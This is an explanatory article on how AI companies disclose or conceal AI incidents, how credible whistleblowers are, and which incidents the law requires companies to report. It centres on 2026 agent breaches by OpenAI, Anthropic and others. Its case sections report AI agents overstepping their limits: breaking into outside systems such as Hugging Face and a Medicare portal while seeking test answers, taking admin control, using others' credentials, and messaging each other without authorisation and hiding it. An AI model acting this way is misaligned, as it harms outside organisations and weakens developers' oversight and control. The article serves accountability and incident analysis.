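# Corporate cover-ups of AI incidents and the credibility of whistleblowers

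## What counts as an incident, a cover-up and a whistleblower

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, or the way people handle one, causes harm, breaks the limits its operators set for it, or comes close to doing either. The companies that build AI systems usually learn of incidents first and largely decide what regulators, customers and the public hear about them. A cover-up occurs when a company deliberately hides an incident from people it misled or had a duty to inform. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

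Disputes over these questions became prominent in 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) hacked into other companies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the most serious hack. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information.

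Outsiders have little evidence for judging that dispute, because the company holds nearly all the records. Its staff can read a model's logs and see how it behaves in training, before it has customers who might notice a fault. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the major regulations and standards leave monitoring mainly to the organisations that develop, supply or run a system, which use operational data that only they can see. Public databases of AI incidents depend on press reports and voluntary submissions. Even a victim may need the company's help to learn what happened. After the 2026 hacks, OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity and began notifying the organisations whose systems they had affected.

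Human insiders are still needed alongside automated monitoring. A 2025 analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of them. The figure covers cloud services and, as cited, does not separate staff from customers, so it is only a rough guide to how often employees catch a misbehaving model.

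### Incidents

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must actually occur. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, limits the term to events that lead to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly have led to such harm, including near misses, are "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also counts near harm as an incident. Another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, limits the term to events that become public, so an event that was completely covered up would not count as an incident.

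The broader definition, which includes near misses, works better for questions of concealment. Near misses are the easiest events for a company to keep secret because they have no victims to complain. They can also be as informative as accidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

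The clearest kind of incident is harm to outsiders. For example, when OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face, they harmed a business that had no say in how OpenAI ran them.

A model can also exceed its authorised limits without hurting anyone outside the company. OpenAI's agents communicated with each other without authorisation over the same summer and tried to hide it. This would have been an incident even if they had never left the company's own computers, because authorised limits are how a developer keeps control of a system it does not fully understand. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on developers of the most capable models, does not always require harm either. Most of its definition of a "critical safety incident" requires injury or other harm, but one clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, provided that this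 happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Other incidents are human failures that breach the company's security or its own safety rules. Stealing a copy of a model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training, which for practical purposes are the model) is a breach of security, while releasing a model without the tests that company policy requires is a breach of the rules. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo alleged something close to the second kind, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024).

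Safety and security incidents call for different kinds of report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. A company whose model weights have been stolen is therefore the injured party, and its reluctance to talk may look quite different from that of a company whose agent has injured somebody else. Real events do not always fit a single category. The Hugging Face hack harmed an outsider and also involved agents doing what nobody had authorised.

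### From openness to cover-up

People often confuse the several kinds of conduct that fall between full openness and a cover-up. To distinguish them, suppose that on 1 March an engineer at a company discovers that an AI agent has copied customer records from another firm's server, and the law requires the company to tell a regulator within 15 days.

| Step | What the company does | Is it a cover-up? |
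|---|---|---|
| Prompt disclosure | Tells the regulator and the other firm within days, and sends corrections as it learns more | No |
| Late disclosure | Tells them in June | Only if someone deliberately held the news back |
| Partial disclosure | Reports "unusual network activity" and leaves out the copied records | Yes, if the omission was deliberate |
| Silence where no duty exists | Does not mention a second agent, which broke its limits but stayed on the company's own computers | No, unless the company's other statements mislead people about it |
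| Silence in breach of a duty | Never tells the regulator about the records | Yes, if the silence was deliberate |
| False statements to investigators | Tells the regulator's investigators that the agent copied nothing | Yes, if the speaker knew better |

Most of the conditions in the last column concern intent. A company may disclose an incident late because it is covering it up, because it is disorganized, or because it did not notice what its own system had done. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, so a company that detects an incident months later and reports it the following week has met the deadline. This is fair to a company that did not know, but it also creates an awkward incentive, because weak monitoring postpones the duty to report.

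Companies can often stay silent about an incident without breaching any duty, because the duties to report are narrow. California's SB 53 has a clause on the theft of a model's weights, but it requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Other laws or contracts may still require one. People may reasonably criticise a developer that has no duty to report a theft and says nothing, but its silence is not a cover-up. It becomes a cover-up if the developer knows about the theft and then assures the public that its weights are secure. Even when no report is due, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

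Partial disclosure is the hardest step to recognise from outside, since every sentence in the company's account may be true. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. A company could, for example, announce "an incident" when the same fault occurred forty times. It could defend that count, but its readers would misjudge the danger.

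False statements to investigators are the most serious conduct on the scale because they hinder investigators from correcting the rest. An investigator can make up for a late or incomplete report by asking questions, as long as the answers are honest.

### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

A company often has a sound reason to withhold information about an incident. But a company with something to hide would give the same reasons, and an outsider usually cannot tell whether a company is hiding something.

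A company has the strongest case for withholding details of an incident when they would reveal an unpatched vulnerability. If an agent got into a server through a flaw in widely used software, publishing the method before the flaw is fixed would let criminals use it. California's legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public-records law partly for this reason, finding that their contents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The reason no longer applies once the software's maker issues a fix and users install it, but the company may be the only party that knows when that happens. Even before then, a company can usually say that an incident occurred, and when, without describing the flaw.

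A company that names a cause before finishing its investigation may have to retract it, because early accounts of complicated failures are frequently wrong. But the company also decides how long its investigation lasts. SB 53 deals with this by requiring "a short and plain statement" within the 15 days and letting the developer amend it later. For the events the law covers, a company that is still investigating can therefore keep its first report brief, but it still has to file one.

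Trade secrets raise a different problem, because a detailed explanation of why a model failed can show competitors how the company built it. When a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, an outsider cannot check the claim without seeing the secret. California lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish, along with material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the original text for five years, which allows someone with legal powers to compare it with the published version.

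Staff privacy protects people who deserve it, such as an engineer who made an honest mistake or a colleague who reported it in confidence. It can also shield a manager who overrode a warning. And it can let a company dismiss someone without giving details, so the public can't check either side's story. Leaving out names addresses most of the legitimate privacy concerns, although in a small team the facts alone may identify someone.

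### Whistleblowers

*Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* sets out a definition by Janet Near and Marcia Miceli that social scientists commonly use. They define whistleblowing as the disclosure by members of an organisation, including former members and job applicants, of the employer's illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to people or organisations who may be able to act. The article objects that this is too narrow, since customers, suppliers and auditors also observe wrongdoing. One reason to stay close to Near and Miceli's definition is that people who learn of wrongdoing through their work depend economically on the organisation they would be reporting, as the preamble to the European Union's whistleblower protection law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), points out. Bystanders don't have this dependence, so they don't need protection from retaliation. The directive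 does cover contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and trainees, who can also suffer for speaking up.

The ordinary meaning of "whistleblower" is wider than any legal one. It includes an engineer who warns that a lawful product is dangerous, whereas the EU directive protects reports of breaches in listed areas of EU law, conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules, and attempts to conceal either. Someone whose only complaint is a quarrel with a colleague is not usually called a whistleblower, and the directive lets member states send such grievances to other procedures.

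It also matters where the person takes the concern. An internal report, such as a call to the anonymous hotline that OpenAI has run since 2024, stays within the organisation. A report to an authority goes to a public body with the power to act, as when OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 that the company's confidentiality agreements broke federal law. A public statement makes the information available to everyone. The best-known so far is an open letter of June 2024 in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn about AI risks. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, describes all three examples. A private conversation with an outside safety organisation does not fit neatly into any of these categories, and such conversations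 are one of the issues in the 2026 dismissals. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers, wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to such organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

Most whistleblowers report internally, according to the studies behind the European Union's whistleblower directive. The warnings that reach newspapers therefore come disproportionately from people for whom internal reporting failed, who never trusted internal channels, or who had already left.

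Those who left may have resigned or been dismissed, which affects what an outsider has to work out. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at the AI developer Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" and gave no specific reason for leaving. A person who resigns chooses when to leave and usually faces no accusation from the employer. A dismissal comes with an accusation that may be true or may be a pretext for getting rid of a critic, and both sides then have an interest in how the public sees the earlier warning. None of this settles whether the warning was right, since a company can have good cause to dismiss someone who was correct about a danger.

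Many of the public warnings come from former employees, mainly because they have less to lose. By AIWI's account, eight of the 13 signatories of the 2024 open letter had left their companies, and six of those eight gave their names. Only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The others feared retaliation, Kokotajlo said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). Research on other industries has also found that the prospect of dismissal or harassment makes employees less willing to report, as *Examining Whistleblowing Intention* explains.

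Employees of AI companies have even more to lose by speaking out because much of their pay is equity, meaning shares or share-like units in the company. They can still face this pressure after they leave. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company, with OpenAI. His refusal put at risk vested equity (units he had already earned) that press estimates valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, though OpenAI later said it would not cancel anyone's vested units. He was also still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. Platformer suggested that such agreements might explain why the accusations made in 2024 seemed so insubstantial.

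Fear probably explains only part of current employees' silence. People who are alarmed by what a company does are more likely to leave it, and those who remain may disagree with them. Platformer's impression in 2024 was that most OpenAI employees seemed content. So the silence of current staff does not show that they secretly agree with the critics or that they have confidence in the company. Current employees do occasionally speak out. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that when another Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", a senior colleague publicly agreed.

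A company's defenders may answer a warning by calling its author a disgruntled former employee. This attributes a motive, resentment, without addressing whether the claim is true. Resentment is also weak evidence about the claim, because an engineer fired for reporting a real danger will be angry, and so will one fired for poor work who then invents a danger. Under EU law, protection depends on whether the person had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true at the time, regardless of motive, so it covers honest mistakes but not deliberate falsehoods. Motive still has some bearing on whether to believe a claim, because resentment can lead people to exaggerate or choose their facts. This matters much more when the claim rests on the speaker's word alone than when the speaker can produce a document that others can check.

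## How to establish what a company knew and when it told others

An outsider judging whether a company hid an incident can start by establishing four dates: when the incident happened, when someone inside the company detected it, when the company notified those affected, and when the public learned of it. The outsider can then ask who disclosed the incident first, what the company left out, and whether any of its statements were false.

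### The four dates

Evidence for the four dates tends to come from different people. A victim can date the intrusion from its own logs, without the responsible company's help. Whoever received a warning has the e-mail and its time of arrival. Anyone can check when a public statement appeared, but companies edit their posts, so it helps to save a copy. Detection is the hardest to date, because outsiders see the company's alerts, tickets and staff messages only when the company publishes them, an official demands them or an insider reveals them.

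News reports often give the time between an event and its disclosure as if all of it measured concealment. In the usual order of events, it is the sum of three intervals:

*event to public disclosure = event to detection + detection to notice + notice to public disclosure*

Suppose two companies each run an AI agent that breaks into a customer's server on 1 March, and both announce the break-in on 30 May, 90 days later. Engineers at the first company discovered the break-in on 28 May and told the customer the next day. Engineers at the second discovered it on 3 March but didn't tell the customer until 29 May. The first company has poor monitoring, while the second knew about the break-in for 87 days before telling its customer.

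The time between when a company detects an incident and when it notifies the victim is the best guide to whether it concealed something. During that time, the company knows about the danger and the victim does not, so the victim can't change its passwords or check what the intruder took. Before detecting the incident, the company had nothing to disclose. Once notified, the victim can protect itself and may want to delay publication while it repairs the flaw.

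Detection can happen in stages. Monitoring software may raise an alert days before an engineer looks at it, and the engineer may not understand it or may not tell anyone with the authority to notify outsiders. A company that wants to look prompt can choose the latest stage as the date it "became aware", so an investigator should ask for the date of each one. If staff ignored repeated alerts or managers switched monitoring off, a late detection date may show that the company preferred not to know.

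Who disclosed the incident first also matters. A company that announces an incident nobody else knows about gives up a real chance to keep it secret, which is good evidence of openness. An announcement made only after a victim or reporter has spoken is weaker evidence, but it does not show concealment unless the company already knew about the incident.

An investigator can find omissions by comparing a company's successive statements with each other and with the victim's account. A contradiction may show that a statement was false. To show that it was a lie, the investigator also needs evidence that the speaker knew the truth at the time.

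### Two earlier cases

The self-driving car company Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, reported a serious crash within a day but later admitted to a criminal charge. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the crash, which happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car failed to detect that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

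The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash by videoconference to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show video of the dragging, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report, which had to cover what happened after the crash, and again left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report, even when it filed another one ten days after the crash.

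Cruise's offence was filing a false report, which the dates alone would not reveal. It knew about the crash at once, told the regulator the next day and handed over the video, the most damaging evidence. But its report omitted facts that the form asked for, and that omission would not be excused even if every sentence in the report were true. Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, which puts its conduct at the most serious end of the scale from openness to cover-up. Handing over the video did not make up for the false report.

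It took legal powers to settle whether Cruise had meant to hide what it knew. An outsider who knew only that the company had tried to play a video of the crash during the videoconference might reasonably have excused it, because people who plan to hide something don't usually try to show it. The public learned in January 2024 that the Justice Department was investigating (Liedtke, 2024), and the department announced its agreement with Cruise that November, 13 months after the crash. Prosecutors agreed to put off the case for three years, so Cruise had reasons to sign besides guilt. Even so, its signed admission of intent is much stronger evidence than exists for any of the AI incidents of 2026.

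Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and agreed to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it each year. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for the incomplete reports (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. The loss of its right to operate was probably worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence after regulators said its cars endangered the public, and Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide. Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for investigating itself thoroughly, publishing the findings and making witnesses available, so a company that has concealed something still has a reason to disclose it.

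Unlike Cruise, OpenAI said nothing to the public after a breach in 2023, and it is not known to have made a false statement about it. Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in July 2024 (*A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*) that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the police, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

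The gap of more than a year between the breach and the press report is weak evidence of a cover-up. OpenAI was the victim, it told its staff and directors, and on the facts reported it had no duty to tell anyone else. People could still object to the decision, because the executives alone judged that the hacker was harmless, and nobody outside the company could check their judgement until an insider talked to a reporter.

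### The agent incidents of 2026

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered other organisations' systems. The table gives the four dates for each case, with "unknown" for any date that has no reliable source.

| Incident | Event | Developer detected it | Developer told those affected | Public disclosure | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; traced to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
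| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
| OpenAI: German-language wiki | Unknown | Unknown; weeks before publication, according to critics | Unknown | 4 September | Reuters |
| OpenAI: US government sites | Summer | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
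| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Unknown |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmed about 19 September | The press |

OpenAI has the most rows, but this doesn't show that it had the most incidents, because a developer that never looked for incidents would have no rows. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its old records for other incidents, and it has since extended the search back to November 2025.

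### Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had reached some of the company's internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, but it promised to contact anyone affected. This shows that a company can disclose an incident before it understands it. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own.

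OpenAI published its chronology on 26 August in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a 37-page technical report. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion at Hugging Face had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI staff to unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had found traces of OpenAI's systems in their own records. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

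On this chronology, only about a day passed between detection and notice. Hugging Face took part in the exchanges of 17 and 20 July and could contradict OpenAI's account of them if it were wrong. The claim that nobody at OpenAI had made the connection before 19 July rests on the company's own records. This matters because if someone there had already suspected the company's agents, the inquiry of 17 July would look like an attempt to find out what the victim knew. Nothing published suggests that anyone had this suspicion.

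*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), criticizes OpenAI for disclosing the attack only after the victim had. The order of events is correct, but the criticism is fair only if OpenAI had traced the attack to itself before the victim disclosed it.

OpenAI did know earlier that its agents were misbehaving. Its technical report describes several signs that it missed:

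- In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using an internal service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff opened a security incident after the agents' activity had knocked the same service offline. They found that the agents had gained an administrator's control over it. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the main attack on Hugging Face began.

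These signs show that OpenAI already had an internal incident, since its agents had broken their authorised limits, and that it continued testing after a partial repair. They do not show that it concealed the attack, which had not yet happened. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or grasp its significance in early July, although the responders of 27 June had identified the board. Either poor communication between teams or a culture in which people avoided passing on bad news would explain this. Investigators could tell which from staff messages, by checking whether anyone had tried to warn the leaders and been ignored.

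OpenAI disclosed these failures itself in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its headline from facts OpenAI had published, including its concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's report also disclosed that in May other agents had used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users, which OpenAI believes has no connection to the July attack. A company trying to minimise the affair could have left this out, and outsiders would probably not have noticed.

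OpenAI's account changed over time. In July it attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it described as pre-release, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By August it was attributing most of the activity to an internal research model that it had never intended to release. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI had also added that the agents made limited use of four accounts on other services. Dubach argues that such changes are a failure only if the company makes them silently. This is right, because dated corrections let readers see what a company believed at each stage, and silent edits destroy part of that evidence.

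Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined internal records and published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's post-mortem supports OpenAI's claim that the agents meant no harm and were looking for answers to a test. One of the employees who wrote the post-mortem said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

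The outside analysis cannot settle what OpenAI knew. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. This window covers the attack but leaves out the sightings in May, the decision of 27 June not to stop the test and the response of 5 July. It also ends before the days when OpenAI says it discovered its own involvement. The limit may have been practical, since the researchers had only a few weeks and called the investigation "brief". But it leaves the public dependent on OpenAI for the dates that matter most to any charge of concealment.

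On the published evidence, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack promptly once it had traced the agents. A message showing that someone at OpenAI had linked its agents to Hugging Face before 19 July would change that judgement. OpenAI did not disclose the earlier misbehaviour, but it had no duty to do so unless a reporting law covered it.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is worse for OpenAI because the company knew about the incident and waited to tell others. In June, an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines when it got past the restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

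Sources disagree about when OpenAI's agent accessed the Australian health department's website. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, but most accounts give 18 June, and documents tabled in the Australian parliament support June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on those documents, reports that the agent got in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's notice arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the notice. The gap was 83 days if both dates are taken from the same calendar.

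This figure makes the delay look worse than it was, because OpenAI spent most of the time unaware of the breach:

| Interval, in Australian time | Length |
|---|---|
| Event (19 June) to detection (12 August at the latest) | Up to 54 days |
| Detection to notice (10 September) | At least 29 days |
| Notice to public disclosure (24 September) | 14 days |

The 54 days reflect poor monitoring. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review old records, which covered billions of agent runs. But it has to explain the 29 days, because its security team had already documented the incident and the portal's operators knew nothing about it.

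OpenAI explained the delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He added that the company had learned it is better to inform people "even with partial information", which implies that it had been waiting to learn more. This is plausible for a team with so many records to review. But OpenAI had told Hugging Face within a day, on equally incomplete information, when Hugging Face had already gone public. Nobody outside the company knew about the Australian breach, and OpenAI took four weeks to disclose it. The contrast is some evidence that outside pressure made OpenAI act faster, but it does not show that anyone decided to keep the Australian breach secret.

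OpenAI also delivered the news poorly. It e-mailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, uses for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The e-mail described a "security vulnerability", but it did explain that an OpenAI model had found and used it, and it offered a briefing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the way OpenAI gave notice was unacceptable. The e-mail was weak notice, but a company that wanted to keep the breach secret would be very unlikely to have sent it.

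The e-mail also seems to have contained an error. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated the reassurance. OpenAI gave a fuller account in its public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the version in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Unless OpenAI meant something different by "credentials" each time, the first statement was wrong. The error matters because an agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them. An honest mistake remains the likelier explanation, since there is no evidence that the person who wrote the e-mail knew better, and the correction came from OpenAI itself.

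The Australian government was partly to blame for the two weeks that passed between OpenAI's notice and the public announcement. Its staff took five days to confirm the flaw and nine to tell the prime minister's office. By 18 September, the agency's chief information security officer was planning to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Albanese ordered an inquiry into why government systems had not detected the intrusion, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

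In the meantime, OpenAI published a report on 26 August that described the Hugging Face attack as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". Two weeks earlier, its security team had logged the Medicare breach, in which an agent had also broken into an outsider's system while looking for an answer. The circumstances differed, because the report attributed the Hugging Face attack partly to impossible tasks and messages between agents. OpenAI also had a good reason not to name a portal whose flaw was still unfixed. But readers who had known about the Medicare breach would have had grounds to doubt that the Hugging Face attack was an outlier. The word "outlier" is therefore hard to defend, though it doesn't amount to a false statement.

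On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. The Medicare breach did not appear to be among them. Tom's Hardware explains that the framework sets a slower process for cases involving third parties, for security reasons. When the framework was published, the government already knew about the breach and was still investigating, so this omission is much easier to excuse than the four weeks of silence in August and September.

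The impact of the breach was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling it "relatively minor", and he considered the agents' contacts with three other Australian sites entirely normal. OpenAI later acknowledged failed attempts to get past the access controls of one of those sites, and doubted whether all the information available on another was meant to be public. Companies rarely volunteer that their conduct was worse than a minister has said, and OpenAI deserves credit for doing so.

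The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI disclosed late, which the company has admitted. Calling it a cover-up would require proof that someone at OpenAI deliberately held the news back. The most useful records would be staff messages between 12 August and 10 September about whether, when and how to tell Australia.

### The wiki, the US government sites and other developers

The German-language wiki is the 2026 case in which concealment seems most likely, though the evidence is thin. Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked the site and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it, and they appear to mean this one. They campaign on behalf of whistleblowers and are arguing against the company, so their account needs checking against OpenAI's records. If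 it is accurate, OpenAI knew about the incident and said nothing publicly until others were about to reveal it. Whether this was a cover-up would then depend on whether OpenAI had privately told the wiki's operators, which would make its public silence much easier to defend.

The same article quotes a post by the congressman Pat Ryan saying that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents. A refusal is less serious than a false denial, because the people who asked know that they have not had an answer. But it makes it harder for the company to claim that it had merely been slow to disclose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

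The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had itself disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, and that it paused the training of its latest models hours later. This counts in its favour, but the disclosure came by 25 September, just after the Australian announcement had drawn worldwide attention to the subject, and there is no reliable date for when OpenAI found out. If its staff learned of the probing in August, along with the Medicare breach, the delay would be similar to the one over that breach, but if they learned of it in September, there may have been hardly any delay.

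Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure was voluntary and came nine days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, which may have led Anthropic to search its own records. If so, the delay since April would mostly reflect poor monitoring. If its engineers instead noticed the first breach in April, the company may have left a victim uninformed for three months or more, and the announcement would deserve far less credit. The evidence so far does not show whether the disclosure was late.

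Google's incident happened in May, and the company confirmed it in about the third week of September, after a press report. This counts somewhat against Google, because a company that confirms an event only when a reporter asks has often known for a while, though Google could also have learned of the event from the reporter. Meta's incident became public on 5 August, but a publication date alone is not enough to place a company on the scale. For both incidents, the next step is to contact the organisations whose systems the agents entered and ask when they first heard from the developer. They have the answer in their own e-mail and no obvious reason to protect the company.

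### Blaming one employee

A company can be open about an incident and still mislead people about its cause, for example by blaming an individual. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed an employee in February 2025 after users noticed a change to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, and a new line in Grok's told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this and said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved.

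xAI could not hide the change itself, because it lets anyone read these instructions, and Babuschkin said the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. The explanation is harder to assess. It may well be true, since an employee could want to please Musk without being told to. But the change benefited the company's owner, the claim that he had no part in it rests on the company's word, and the unnamed employee gave no public account. xAI's record of changes to the prompt would show who wrote the line and whether anyone reviewed it.

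Even if one person made the change, that does not explain why xAI let a single employee alter the instructions of a public product without approval. Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should", because users could see the prompt and object. But the public found the fault only after Grok had started following the instruction. OpenAI's August report handled a similar question better. It recorded that on-call staff had advised against stopping the test on 27 June, but it named nobody and also described failures in the company's monitoring and incident response.

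Blaming individuals is sometimes justified. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit partly for making sure that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. But Cruise did so after a long internal investigation, and it gave the government documents and access to witnesses. Babuschkin offered only posts on X, so xAI's explanation remains unverified.

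## Which incidents a developer must report, and how fast

Several laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, require developers of the most capable AI models to report incidents. The California and New York laws apply mostly to incidents that have already caused death, injury or enormous damage. If an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers and reads its files, the agent's developer may therefore not have to report it to either state.

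### The main laws

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Much the same developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
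| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
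| Public? | No, but the state issues anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | The developer need not publish it | The developer need not publish it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers only | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

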